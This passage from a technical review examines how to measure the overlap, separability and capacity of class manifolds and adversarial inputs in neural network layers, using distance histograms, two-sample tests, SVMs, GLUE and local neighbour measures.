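The supplement to Dapello and colleagues' paper may contain a real case. In some of their networks, the variance of the added noise was proportional to each unit's activity. As they increased this noise, a linear classifier became worse at separating clean from attacked versions of an image at several layers. The distance histograms changed visibly at a late layer but not at the early and middle ones. Dapello and colleagues don't explain the disagreement, but a difference confined to a few directions would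 produce it.

### Two spheres that never touch

Distances can also suggest nesting where the sets have no point in common. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, spread points evenly over two spheres in 500 dimensions, with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. Two random directions in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so Pythagoras' theorem gives the typical distances:

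within the inner sphere: √(1 + 1) = 1.41

within the outer sphere: √(1.69 + 1.69) = 1.84

between the spheres: √(1 + 1.69) = 1.64

Distances within the outer sphere are longer than those between the spheres, which is the nested pattern. This pattern correctly describes the convex hulls, since the inner sphere lies inside the hull of the outer one and no hyperplane can separate the two. But it is wrong for the regions themselves, because every point of one sphere is at least 0.3 from every point of the other.

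The histograms also barely overlap, because each has a standard deviation of only 0.03 to 0.04, and the DSI is about 0.99. Under the reading rule, this indicates disjoint sets, so the same three histograms fit two of the rule's descriptions.

More data would not show whether the inner sphere is nested in the outer set. If the outer set filled a solid ball of radius 1.3, the sphere would be nested in it, but the histograms would look almost the same. Only about one part in 10⁵⁷ of the ball's volume lies within a radius of 1, so no realistic sample would contain a point from there.

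Short distances are missing from the histograms for the same reason. In a sample of 10,000 points on the inner sphere, Gilmer and colleagues found that the closest pair was 1.25 apart. They also trained a network that made no errors on 20 million random test points, then searched the inner sphere for points it misclassified. On average, the nearest one they found was 0.18 from a random starting point. Histograms of sampled distances therefore have no entries at the distances where attacks work.

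The distances are enough to separate the spheres if one keeps track of which points each distance joins. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) links every pair of points closer than a threshold slightly above 1.41. With high probability, the inner points are all linked to one another and the outer points have no links, which gives a near-perfect classifier. A histogram pools the distances of all the points, so it loses track of which points each distance joins.

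### What distance-based tests lose

The Gaussian clouds differed in their means, and the spheres differed in their spread. Other differences are harder to detect. In *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension*, Zhu and Shao (2019) studied permutation tests that use either the energy distance or MMD with one of two common kernels. They proved that in high dimensions these tests mainly detect differences in the coordinate means and in the total variance.

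Let M be the sum over coordinates of the squared difference in means, which is the squared gap between the centres. Let V be the absolute difference between the total variances. For samples of n and m points, the results are:

- If M/d or V/d stays above zero as d grows, the power of the tests tends to 1.
- If M and V are both small compared with √(d/nm), the tests lose much of their power when n and m are fixed. When n and m grow, but slowly enough compared with d, the power falls to the false-alarm rate or below.
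- With fixed n and m, the power also falls to the false-alarm rate if the covariance matrices become similar, meaning that the sum of the squared differences between their entries is small compared with d.

The theorem assumes independent points and only weak dependence between coordinates. Units in a trained network are often strongly correlated, so the theorem identifies a possible problem in real layers but doesn't predict it precisely.

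For the two Gaussian clouds with 50 points each, √(d/nm) is 1.4 and M is 25, so the tests keep their power. If the gap were 1, M would be 1, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the difference only about 8% of the time.

Zhu and Shao checked the theory with samples of 70 and 30 points in 500 dimensions. In one simulation, every coordinate of the first set was standard normal. In the second set, they replaced a share of the coordinates with values of −1 or 1, chosen with equal probability, which have the same mean and variance. The energy distance and MMD had little power, however many coordinates they replaced. If they replaced all of them, the two distributions would have no overlap, and any one coordinate would be enough to tell the sets apart.

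Only one of the tests improved as the share of replaced coordinates grew. It used the energy distance with the L1 distance, which adds up absolute differences between coordinates. This version is the sum of the energy distances of the individual coordinates, so small differences in the shapes of many coordinates' distributions accumulate. But it ignores how coordinates depend on one another. When the second set consisted of coin flips in which pairs of coordinates were copies of each other, each coordinate on its own had the same distribution as in the first set, and all the tests lost substantial power.

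The energy distance and MMD also had very little power when some coordinates of one set had a standard deviation 5% larger, although V was not zero. This is the cancellation that Biswas and Ghosh designed their test to avoid. Their test worked well here, but it had almost no power against a small shift in means or against the coin flips.

On real recordings of earthquakes and of electricity use by kitchen appliances, the L1 test again had the highest power. On light spectra of fruit purees, all the tests did well with few samples.

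#### Why the identity theorem still holds

The identity theorem is about exact distributions in a fixed number of dimensions. The true energy distance between normal and coin-flip points is above zero, as the theorem requires, but tiny compared with the random variation in a sample of 100 points.

*Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) derives how much data MMD needs to detect different kinds of difference. If the total number of points N grows more slowly than √d, MMD detects only differences in means and total variance. If N grows more slowly than d^(3/2), it mainly detects differences in means and covariances, and if N grows more slowly than d^(7/2), it mainly detects differences in the first four moments. Coin flips and normal variables first differ in their fourth moment. For 500 coordinates, d^(3/2) is about 11,000, so 100 points fall far short, though this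 comparison is rough because the results are growth rates and not exact thresholds. The energy distance behaves the same way.

These tests can lose power as dimension rises, even when the distance between class centres stays the same. In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) kept the centres of two Gaussian clouds exactly 1 apart and found that the power of MMD fell with dimension for every kernel width they tried. They explain that some early simulations showed no such loss because of how they were set up. If every coordinate's mean shifts by 1, for example, the distance between the centres grows like √d, which makes the problem easier with each added dimension. The error in estimating MMD doesn't grow with dimension, but MMD itself can shrink, which makes the difference harder to detect.

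### Choices that change the verdict

Changing the distance metric does not remove concentration. *Interpreting the Curse of Dimensionality from Distance Concentration and Manifold Effect* (2024) extends the result for Euclidean distance to several other metrics, including cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. The metric can still change the answer completely. The two concentric spheres differ only in radius, so they are identical when measured by angle. Guan and Loew found that DSI behaved similarly with Euclidean and L1 distances, but they compared the metrics on simple pairs of clusters, where the differences found by Zhu and Shao would not appear.

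In real layers, a few directions often account for most of the variance. This makes distances concentrate less, but it can hide a gap between classes more thoroughly. Suppose ten of 5,000 directions have variance 500, the rest have variance 1, and the class centres are 28.3 apart along one of the low-variance directions. If all variances were 1, this gap would shift the histogram by 4 standard deviations. The shift in the squared distances is still 800, but their standard deviation is now about 4,500, so the histograms coincide again even though the best hyperplane makes practically no errors.

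The histogram itself can show this problem. For a Gaussian cloud, 2(m/s)² is an effective number of dimensions, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the squared within-set distances. It is 5,000 when all directions have equal variance and about 40 in this example. A value far below the number of units means that a few directions largely determine the distances.

The usual way to rescale coordinates, dividing each by its standard deviation across both samples, makes the problem worse if the gap lies along a single coordinate, because the gap itself inflates that coordinate's standard deviation. The division reduces the squared gap from 800 to about 4, while the standard deviation of the squared distances is about 200. Dividing by the standard deviation within the sets instead leaves the gap at 28.3 and restores the shift of 4 standard deviations, but units that hardly vary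 within either set can then dominate the distances.

Researchers often use random projection to shorten large representations before analysing them. It roughly preserves the ratios between distances, but it can greatly shrink a gap that lies in one direction. Projecting the two Gaussian clouds from 5,000 dimensions to 500 shrinks the gap from 5 to about 1.6 and leaves the variance in each remaining direction at 1, so the lowest possible error rises from 0.6% to about 21%. Dapello and colleagues reduced the activations of one auditory network to 2,048 dimensions before running their classifier test. In the Gaussian example, a random projection to that size would raise the lowest possible error to about 5.5%. Projection also mixes the coordinates, so the L1 distance loses its advantage on data such as the coin flips.

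Principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions with the most variance, can make pairwise distances more reliable or less reliable. In Vandaele and colleagues' 1,770-dimensional data on gene activity in cells, linking each cell to its nearest neighbours wrongly joined separate branches of development. The links followed the branches much better after PCA reduced the data to two dimensions. But in the example with ten dominant directions, keeping only the top ten would delete the gap.

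Collecting more points smooths the histograms but doesn't move them apart, so it helps statistical tests far more than plots. It also lowers the score for two sets with the same distribution. When Guan and Loew doubled the number of points in their two samples from the same square, DSI halved to 0.003. A score should therefore be compared with a baseline from samples of the same size.

A class made of several clusters can appear to contain another class that it barely overlaps. Suppose that, in the plane, class A has two equal clusters centred at (−5, 0) and (5, 0), class B has one at (0, 0), and every cluster has a standard deviation of 1. The root mean square distances are 7.3 within A, 2 within B and 5.4 between them. This is the nested pattern, although the classes share less than 2% of their mass. The histogram of distances within A has two peaks, which reveal the separate clusters.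 If the clusters are instead at the corners of a square, with A's two on one diagonal and B's two on the other, all three mean squared distances are equal.

The choice of layer can also affect the answer. Earlier researchers had found that MMD with a Gaussian kernel failed to distinguish clean images from attacked ones. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, reproduced this failure on CIFAR-10 pixels. They then built a kernel on representations from a late layer of a trained classifier and tuned it for statistical power. With sets of 500 images and an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the new test detected all six kinds of attack they tried better than the alternatives.

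The earlier permutation tests produced too many false alarms because they treated four attacked copies of one photograph as four independent samples of attacked photographs. Copies made with independent random starts are a valid sample of that one photograph's cloud, but they give little information about the rest of its class.

### A measurement protocol

The following steps guard against most of these errors.

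1. Choose the two sets, the layer and the sense of overlap before looking at any distances. To compare clean and attacked images across a class, use different photographs in the two sets, and keep all copies of one photograph together when shuffling or splitting.
2. Check for duplicates. Dapello and colleagues found that a 64-step attack often returned the same altered image from different starting points, so they used a one-step attack with random starts to sample the clouds.
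3. Compute the variance in each direction and the effective number of dimensions. Run the analysis on the raw representations and again after dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation within the sets. Avoid random projection if the full representations fit in memory.
4. Plot the three histograms and look for double peaks. If a class has several clusters, analyse them separately. Report the difference between within-set and between-set distances for each set, with its sign.
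5. Make a split-half baseline. Divide A at random into two halves, score them as if they were different sets, and repeat many times. Do the same for B. Then score random subsets of A against subsets of B of the same size. For the Gaussian clouds with 50 points each, the split-half estimates of the squared gap would mostly lie between −16 and 16, while the estimates for A against B would centre on 25.
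6. Test whether the method could have found a gap. Shift one half of A by a known amount, such as five within-set standard deviations along one direction, and score the halves again. If the score hardly changes, similar histograms for A and B are no evidence of overlap.
7. Run a permutation test to check whether the sets differ at all, and repeat the analysis with the L1 distance and with at least two sample sizes.
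8. Add a second measure of a different kind. The most useful is the error of a linear classifier on points kept out of its training, followed by that of a nonlinear one.

When the measures disagree, the pattern of disagreement helps to identify the arrangement:

| Distance histograms | Linear classifier | Nonlinear classifier | Likely arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coincide | Separates the sets | Separates the sets | A gap in a few directions, hidden by variation in the others |
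| Nested pattern | Fails | Separates the sets | One set surrounds the other, with little or no shared mass |
| Coincide | Fails | Separates the sets | Intertwined sets, or sets that differ in shape but not in mean or spread |
| Coincide | Fails | Fails | Heavy overlap, or too few points to learn the boundary |

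## Can a linear classifier separate the sets, and how easily?

Two sets of points can have nearly identical distance histograms even though a hyperplane separates them almost perfectly. A direct way to measure linear separability is to train a linear classifier on some of the points and test it on the rest. The usual choice is a support vector machine (SVM), which finds the hyperplane with the widest margin between the two sets. If no hyperplane separates them fully, the SVM allows some errors but penalizes them.

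### The held-out test

Dapello and colleagues use this test to compare clean and attacked versions of the same input. They train an SVM on 80% of the points, measure its error on the other 20%, and divide that by the error from random guessing, which is 50% for two sets of equal size. An error of 10% gives a score of 0.2, on a scale from 0 for perfect separation to 1 for chance.

The score is noisy when the sets are small. With 50 points in each set, only 20 points are left for testing. If the true error is 25%, the score should be 0.5, but a single split could easily give anything from 0.1 to 0.9. Averaging over many random splits reduces this noise.

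The score also depends on how many points the classifier learns from. For the two Gaussian clouds in 5,000 dimensions, the score is about 0.01 with the best hyperplane but about 0.4 with one estimated from 50 points per set. So a high score may mean that the sets overlap or that the sample is too small. One way to check is to add points and see whether the score keeps falling.

### Why training error is uninformative

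Error on the training points can't replace the held-out test, because in a large layer a hyperplane can separate almost any small collection of points. The reason is a counting result that Thomas Cover published in 1965. Chung and colleagues use it as the starting point for their theory. It gives the number of ways of labelling P points in N dimensions that a hyperplane through the origin can separate:

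C(P, N) = 2 × [the sum of (P − 1 choose k) for k from 0 to N − 1]

The formula comes from adding one point at a time. Every separable labelling of the old points allows at least one label for the new point. It allows both labels only if some separating hyperplane passes through the new point. Forcing the hyperplane through a point removes one dimension, so C(P, N − 1) labellings allow both. Therefore C(P + 1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N − 1), and repeating this step gives the formula. The points must be in general position, meaning that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent, which rules out duplicate points.

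If P is no larger than N, the sum includes every term and C(P, N) equals 2^P, the total number of labellings. A hyperplane can then separate the points under any labelling. In a layer with 100 units, this is true for any 100 points. With 150 points, a random labelling is almost always separable. The probability that it is separable falls to exactly one half with 200 points and to less than one in 1,000 with 250.

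The last hidden layer of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has 2,048 units. A linear SVM trained on this layer's activations for 50 photographs from each of two classes can reach zero training error even if the class labels are assigned at random. With random labels, its error on unseen photographs would be about 50%.

An SVM usually has an offset, so its hyperplane need not pass through the origin. Adding an offset is equivalent to adding one dimension. For example, four points at the corners of a square have 16 possible labellings, and a line with an offset can separate C(4, 3) = 14 of them. The other two are the XOR labellings, in which diagonally opposite corners have the same label and adjacent corners have different labels.

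### What a high score leaves open

A score near 1 means that no flat boundary separates the classes well, though a curved one still might. For the two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, the best hyperplane cuts a cap off the outer sphere and has a score of about 0.94, although distance from the centre separates them perfectly. For four tight clusters in the XOR arrangement, the best line cuts off one corner and has a score of 0.5, but a classifier with a curved boundary would make no errors.

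A score of 0 doesn't show how easily the sets can be separated, because two sets that a hyperplane only just separates can get the same score as two that are far apart.

### Manifold capacity

Manifold capacity measures how easily a hyperplane can separate classes. In a layer with N units and P class manifolds, each class is randomly labeled +1 or −1, and the test is whether a hyperplane through the origin can put all the +1 classes on one side and all the −1 classes on the other. When N and P are large, the probability of success falls sharply from almost 1 to almost 0 as P/N passes a critical value, which is the capacity, α. In a layer with 1,000 units, a capacity of 0.1 means a hyperplane can typically split about 100 classes.

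The capacity for single points is 2, by Cover's result, and this is the value for clean photographs in a network without noise. Larger manifolds have a lower capacity. Chung and colleagues calculate it for the opposite extreme, in which each manifold extends without limit in D randomly oriented directions. The hyperplane must then be parallel to all PD directions, which leaves N − PD dimensions for separating P points. That is possible while P is less than 2(N − PD), so the capacity is 1/(D + 1/2). With ten directions per class, it is about 0.095.

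Real manifolds lie between these extremes, and their radius and dimension largely determine where. The theory derives both from *anchor points*. For a given labelling, the widest-margin hyperplane depends on at most one point from the convex hull of each class, called its anchor point, much as an ordinary SVM depends only on the points nearest the boundary. Changing the labels or moving the other classes changes the anchor point, so each class has a distribution of them. *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) describes the manifold radius R as the spread of the anchor points relative to the distance between class centres, and the manifold dimension D as their spread across different directions.

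Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, give the approximation for manifolds that extend in many directions:

α ≈ (1 + R⁻²) / D

Dapello and colleagues combine radius and dimension into the *manifold width*, W = R√D. Substituting this into the formula gives α ≈ 1/D + 1/W². If the width is much greater than 1, the second term is small and the capacity approaches 1/D, a condition that Li and colleagues call entangled. The approximation fails for very narrow manifolds. Below a width of about 0.7, it gives a capacity above 2, which is higher than the capacity for single points.

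High *centre correlation*, the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of class centres, also lowers capacity. If the centres of cats and dogs lie in nearly the same direction from the origin, it is hard to find a hyperplane through the origin that puts them on opposite sides, which random labelling requires half the time.

The cosine similarity between class centres depends on where the origin is. ReLU units never have negative activity, so even unrelated centres tend to point in similar directions. If two unrelated vectors of standard normal values have their negative values set to zero, their cosine similarity is about 0.32. Researchers should state whether they subtracted the overall mean before computing the similarity.

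### GLUE and the critical number of dimensions

The original theory assumes random labels and a simple statistical form for the correlations between classes. In *Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency Reveals Structure and Computation in Neural Populations*, Chou, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that the theory's capacity estimates for brain recordings often differed from simulated capacity. Their replacement, GLUE, drops both assumptions, computes capacity from the data points and whichever labellings the researcher chooses, and closely matched the simulations.

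GLUE starts from a procedure that one can carry out directly:

1. Choose a number of dimensions, n, and project all the points onto a random n-dimensional subspace.
2. Check whether a hyperplane through the origin still separates the classes.
3. Repeat with many random subspaces to estimate the probability of success.
4. Find the smallest n for which this probability is at least one half.

This number is N_crit, the critical number of dimensions, and capacity is P/N_crit. Classes that are easy to separate stay separable in very few dimensions.

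Simulating this is slow, but one can calculate N_crit from the shape of a cone. Once the sign of every point labelled −1 is reversed, a hyperplane separates the classes if all the points lie on one side of it. The cone consists of all weighted sums of these points, with weights of zero or more. If the cone is narrow, the classes can stay separable after projection to a few dimensions, but a wide cone soon wraps around the origin, and then no hyperplane has all the points on one side.

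The cone's width is measured using a random vector t drawn from a standard normal distribution. N_crit is the squared distance from the origin to the point of the cone closest to t, averaged over many draws and labellings. If the cone is a single ray, half of all random vectors point away from it and contribute zero, while the other half contribute 1 on average, so the overall average is 1/2. With P single points in perpendicular directions, each adds 1/2, so N_crit is P/2 and the capacity is 2, which matches Cover's result.

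The closest point of the cone is a weighted sum of data points. For each class, the weighted average of the points that contribute to it is the anchor point for that draw. The anchor points' mean is the class's centre, and their deviations from the mean describe its variation. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues use these two parts to write

N_crit = P · D_eff / (Ψ_eff (1 + R_eff⁻²))

The symbols have the following meanings:

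- **P** is the number of classes.
- **D_eff**, the effective dimension, is roughly the number of directions in which a class's anchor points vary. For randomly oriented spheres it equals the dimension of the sphere.
- **R_eff**, the effective radius, is the size of that variation relative to the length of the centre vector.
- **Ψ_eff**, the effective utility, lies between 0 and 1. It falls when classes become more compact without becoming correspondingly easier to separate.

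For two classes with D_eff = 10 and Ψ_eff = 1, N_crit is 2 × 10 / (1 + 1) = 10 when R_eff is 1. If R_eff falls to 0.5, R_eff⁻² is 4 and N_crit is 20 / (1 + 4) = 4. Halving the radius raises the capacity from 0.2 to 0.5.

Without Ψ_eff, the formula would let N_crit fall to 0 as classes shrink to points. At R_eff = 0.2, for example, setting Ψ_eff to 1 would give an N_crit of 0.77, but two single points in unrelated directions have an N_crit of 1. Ψ_eff prevents this by falling towards 0 as the classes shrink. In the pretrained image classifiers that Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues measured, Ψ_eff was mostly about 0.9, so it changed N_crit by only about a tenth.

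The formula is exact because D_eff, R_eff and Ψ_eff are defined as ratios of averages that cancel to leave N_crit. So it can always divide a change in capacity among the three measures, but it can't show which property of the network caused the change.

#### Do aligned classes help or hurt?

GLUE also measures *axis alignment*, the degree to which different classes vary in the same directions. *Two Speeds of Learning* says that high axis alignment lowers capacity, but Chou, Kim and colleagues list greater alignment among the changes that raise it. In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) also found that capacity rose with axis alignment in simulations with Gaussian clouds.

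The geometry supports the second view. If every class extends without limit in the same ten directions, the hyperplane has to be parallel only to those ten. In a layer with 1,000 units, it could then split about 1,980 classes, compared with about 95 if each class had its own ten directions. Cohen and colleagues found that axis correlations had little effect on capacity in the image classifiers they studied, so the disagreement may matter less for those networks.

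#### The right baseline

N_crit depends on the number of sampled points, so it has to be compared with a baseline. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues used 50 points per class and analysed classes in pairs. If both classes were samples from the same distribution, the labels on the 100 points would be arbitrary, and by Cover's result N_crit would be about 50, whatever the size of the layer. An N_crit of 10 is therefore good evidence of structure with 50 points per class, but not with 10. More generally, the capacity for unstructured classes is 2/M, where M is the number of points per class. Shuffling the labels and repeating the analysis gives an estimate of the baseline.

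The calculation also requires the classes to be separable before any projection, and Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues preprocessed their data to ensure this. A finite N_crit is therefore not evidence that the underlying classes are disjoint.

### Where hyperplanes and distances disagree

Suppose two sets are flat, parallel sheets a small distance apart, and both extend widely in the same ten directions. As the sheets grow, the gap affects the distances between points less and less, and the three distance histograms become almost identical. A hyperplane between the sheets still separates them perfectly, and N_crit never exceeds 11, one dimension for the gap and ten for the shared directions.

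However, capacity can be low even when a classifier trained on the full layer would find a gap between two classes. With 50 points from each of the Gaussian clouds in 5,000 dimensions, N_crit is about 48, barely below the baseline of 50, because random projection shrinks the gap. A hyperplane trained in the full space on the same number of points does much better than chance. *Representational learning by optimization of neural manifolds in an olfactory memory network* explains that an SVM measures how well a decoder with access to every unit can perform, while capacity reflects how many randomly chosen units a decoder needs.

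Distances can distinguish arrangements that no hyperplane-based method can. The SVM and capacity depend only on the sets' convex hulls, which intersect both when one set surrounds the other and when the two interlock. The distance histograms of the concentric spheres show the nested pattern. The two interlocking crescents have the same shape and size, so their within-set distances match and neither can appear to enclose the other.

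Small samples make this weakness worse. A point's direction alone determines which side of a hyperplane through the origin it falls on, so the difference in radius between the two spheres doesn't affect whether the hyperplane separates them. Fifty points from each sphere have the same N_crit, on average, as 100 points from one sphere divided at random, even though the distance histograms barely overlap.

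### How capacity changes through a network

Cohen and colleagues measured capacity at each layer of AlexNet and VGG-16, two early image classifiers trained on ImageNet, using sets of 50 classes. In one analysis, they kept only the highest-scoring 10% of images in each class, about 100 per class.

In AlexNet, the manifold dimension fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the last feature layer, and the radius fell from above 1.4 at the pixels to 0.8. The approximate formula shows how much each change contributes if one ignores centre correlations:

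| Case | Dimension | Radius | Width | Capacity by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early values | 80 | 1.4 | 12.5 | 0.019 |
| Only the radius changes | 80 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 0.032 |
| Only the dimension changes | 20 | 1.4 | 6.3 | 0.076 |
| Both change | 20 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 0.128 |

The first capacity is close to 0.02, the baseline for unstructured classes of 100 points. This agrees with measurements by Cohen and colleagues. At the pixel level, real classes were about as hard to separate as random groups of images, but in the last layers their capacity was about ten times the baseline.

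They also found that the fall in dimension mattered more than the fall in radius. When they replaced the classes in each layer with balls that had the measured dimension but kept the pixel-layer radius, the balls had 90% of the full capacity in early layers and 55% in the last ones. When the balls had the measured radius but kept the pixel-layer dimension, their capacity improved only slightly.

Training produced most of the improvement. The same architecture with random weights hardly increased capacity, and its centre correlations stayed high, whereas in the trained network they fell from layer to layer. Only the trained combination of operations increased capacity consistently, because each operation had mixed effects. ReLU units usually reduced the radius and the centre correlations but increased the dimension. Max pooling, which keeps the largest activity in each small patch, reduced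 the radius and dimension but usually increased the correlations.

Cohen and colleagues tested whether geometry affects capacity by altering the representations directly. Enlarging each class around its centre lowered capacity, and moving the centres to random positions raised it, especially in the first layers. These results are stronger evidence of a causal effect than the correlation between geometry and capacity across layers.

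Li and colleagues found that the margin around the separating hyperplane in ResNets grew about sevenfold from the pixels to the last feature layer, with the number of classes per unit held fixed. Low dimension helps a classifier separate many known classes, but they also found that higher-dimensional classes give lower error when a classifier learns a new category by averaging a handful of examples.

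### What changes during training

Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) used capacity to study how much a network's internal representations change as it learns. In "lazy" learning, a network improves mainly by adjusting how it reads out the features it started with, while in "rich" learning it develops new features for the task. They controlled how rich the learning was with a scale factor on the network's output, and trained two image classifiers, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10.

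Richer training produced higher capacity. In two-layer networks trained on artificial data, capacity distinguished degrees of richness better than the size of the weight changes did. A proof for a two-layer network with a fixed readout shows that, after one training step, capacity increases with the learning rate and accuracy increases with capacity. The proof does not cover later steps or deeper networks, so the support for deep networks comes from the experiments.

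Different combinations of radius and dimension can give the same capacity, so capacity alone doesn't show how the geometry changed. For example, the approximate formula gives a capacity of 0.2 for a radius of 1 with a dimension of 10, and also for a radius of 2 with a dimension of 6.25. Chou, Le and colleagues observed such trade-offs. In two-layer networks, radius and dimension both fell at first as training became richer, but in the richest training the radius grew while the dimension kept falling. Recurrent networks that started from different weights reached about the same final capacity, some with a larger radius and smaller dimension and others with a smaller radius and larger dimension.

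In VGG-11, the geometry of the classes kept changing after accuracy levelled off. The classes first became more compact, then more aligned with one another, then less aligned as they moved apart. In the last stage, their centres became even less aligned.

Separating the training classes well can also make a network less useful for other classes. Chou, Le and colleagues froze their networks trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted a new linear classifier to the last-layer representations of CIFAR-100, which has 100 different classes. Moderately rich training improved accuracy on the new classes, but very rich training reduced it sharply, even though accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed high. In VGG-11, the radius of the new classes grew, and their variation became more aligned with the directions of the class centres. In ResNet-18, the new classes instead spread into more dimensions.

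## Where do adversarial inputs lie among the class manifolds?

An adversarial attack changes one input at a time. The representation of an attacked cat photograph could end up among those of clean cats, among those of clean dogs, or in a region that no clean photograph reaches. Capacity, radius and dimension describe whole class manifolds, so researchers locate the attacked input using measures based on a single point and its neighbours.

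### Measures based on a point's neighbours

The *soft nearest neighbour loss* measures how thoroughly sets of points mix. For each point x_i, every other point x_j gets a weight of exp(−|x_i − x_j|²/T), which falls with distance. If s_i is the share of the total weight that comes from points in the same set as x_i, then

loss = −(average of ln s_i over all points)

The loss is close to 0 when every point's near neighbours come from its own set. When two sets of equal size are thoroughly mixed, about half of each point's neighbourhood comes from its own set, and the loss is about ln 2, or 0.69. The temperature T determines how far the neighbourhood extends. *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks* (Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš, 2022) searches for the T that gives the lowest loss, so a high loss means that the search found no scale at which the sets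 look separate.

The loss can be high even when the sets don't overlap. The two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions don't touch, but points on the outer sphere are typically closer to points on the inner sphere than to one another. With equal numbers of points on each sphere, the loss is at least about 0.69 at every T.

The *k\* distribution*, from Kotyan, Ueda and Vargas (2023), in *k\* Distribution*, describes one class at a time. The k* value of a point is the rank of its nearest neighbour from another class. If the three nearest neighbours of a cat are cats and the fourth is a dog, k* is 4. Kotyan and colleagues divide each value by the number of points in the class, then sort classes by the skewness of the values, which measures how lopsided their distribution is:

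- A *fractured* class has a skewness above 0.5. Most values are low, as when a class consists of small groups with other classes between them.
- An *overlapped* class has a skewness between −0.5 and 0.5. Some points lie in a mixed region and others lie deep inside their own class.
- A *clustered* class has a skewness below −0.5. Most values are high, because most points have only their own class around them.

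The names can mislead, because a class that mixes completely with another counts as fractured. If two equally large classes have the same distribution, each successive neighbour is equally likely to come from either class. Then k* is 1 for half the points, 2 for a quarter and so on, which gives a skewness of about 2.1.

*Local intrinsic dimensionality* (LID) estimates how many dimensions the data fill around a point. In m dimensions, the volume of a ball grows as the mth power of its radius, so doubling the radius takes in about 2^m times as many evenly spread points. If F(r) is the share of the data within a distance r, LID is the limit of r F′(r)/F(r) as r shrinks to zero. This equals m when F(r) is proportional to r^m. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimate it from the distances r_1 to r_k of the k nearest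 neighbours, in increasing order:

LID ≈ −1 / (average of ln(r_i / r_k))

Suppose the four nearest neighbours are at distances of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. The logarithms are −0.69, −0.36, −0.11 and 0, and their average is −0.289. The estimate is −1 divided by this average, or about 3.5. With distances of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, the estimate would be 1.0. The estimate is higher when the neighbours are at similar distances, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball is near its edge.

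Ma and colleagues expected local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) to be high around adversarial examples. An attack can change every pixel, so it usually moves an image off the low-dimensional surface near which clean images lie. The attacked image's neighbours may then come from several such surfaces, which together span more dimensions.

The LID estimate can also be high simply because a point is some distance from the data. Suppose a point on a straight line has neighbours on that line at distances of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, and an attack moves the point 1 unit perpendicular to the line. By Pythagoras' theorem, the distances become 1.00, 1.04, 1.17 and 1.41. The estimate rises from 1.0 to 4.8, although the neighbours are the same and still lie on a line.

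### Leaving the data in input space

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested whether attacked images leave the data manifold. They made a dataset by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating letters from 1,000 fonts, so they knew exactly which images the process could produce. For each attacked letter, they searched for the closest image that the process could make from the same letter and font.

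The image on the manifold closest to the attacked letter was almost always the original, so the attacked letter's distance from the manifold was about equal to the size of the attack's change. This means the attack had moved the image almost perpendicularly to the manifold. The same was true on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, where the manifold near each image was approximated by a flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours.

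Random noise would produce nearly the same result. These images have 784 pixels, so on average only 50/784, or about 6%, of a random change's squared length would lie within a 50-dimensional flat space, and the perpendicular part would be about 97% as long as the whole change. The experiment therefore shows that attacked images leave the manifold, but not that leaving it causes the network's errors.

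Stutz and colleagues also found adversarial examples that stay on the manifold or close to it. They changed the settings of the process that generates each class, or of a model trained to imitate that process, instead of changing pixels directly. One change removed the tail of a handwritten 8. These examples were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples.

An image that lies off the manifold can still have the same representation as a clean image. Suppose an input consists of two numbers, a and b. Clean cats have a = −1, clean dogs have a = 1, and b is 0 for both. One unit computes a + 10b. If an attack raises b from 0 to 0.2 for a cat, it moves the input perpendicularly off the manifold and changes the unit's activity from −1 to 1, the same activity that a clean dog produces. No clean input has b = 0.2, but the unit's activity alone can't distinguish the attacked cat from a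 clean dog.

*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates this effect in ResNet-50 image classifiers. The researchers took two unrelated photographs and gradually changed the first so that its representation in the last hidden layer moved closer to the second's. In an ordinary network, the changed photograph usually still looked like the first but had nearly the same representation as the second.

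Engstrom and colleagues repeated the experiment on adversarially trained networks, which are trained on attacked images with their correct labels. In these networks, the representations matched closely only when the researchers allowed changes much larger than the limit used in training, and the resulting images resembled the second photograph. A small distance between representations is thus better evidence of similar content in adversarially trained networks than in ordinary ones.

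### The path through the layers

Most attacks aim only to change the label, so they don't need to reproduce the representation of a particular clean image. To see where such attacks move an image's representation, Pócoš and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and a deeper network on CIFAR-10.

The experiment used four attacks: PGD with an ℓ∞ limit on the perturbation, two attacks that minimise the change in the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms respectively, and one that alters one pixel at a time until the network misclassifies the image. For each attacked image, the experiment measured what share of the nearest training images from the correct and predicted classes belonged to the correct class.

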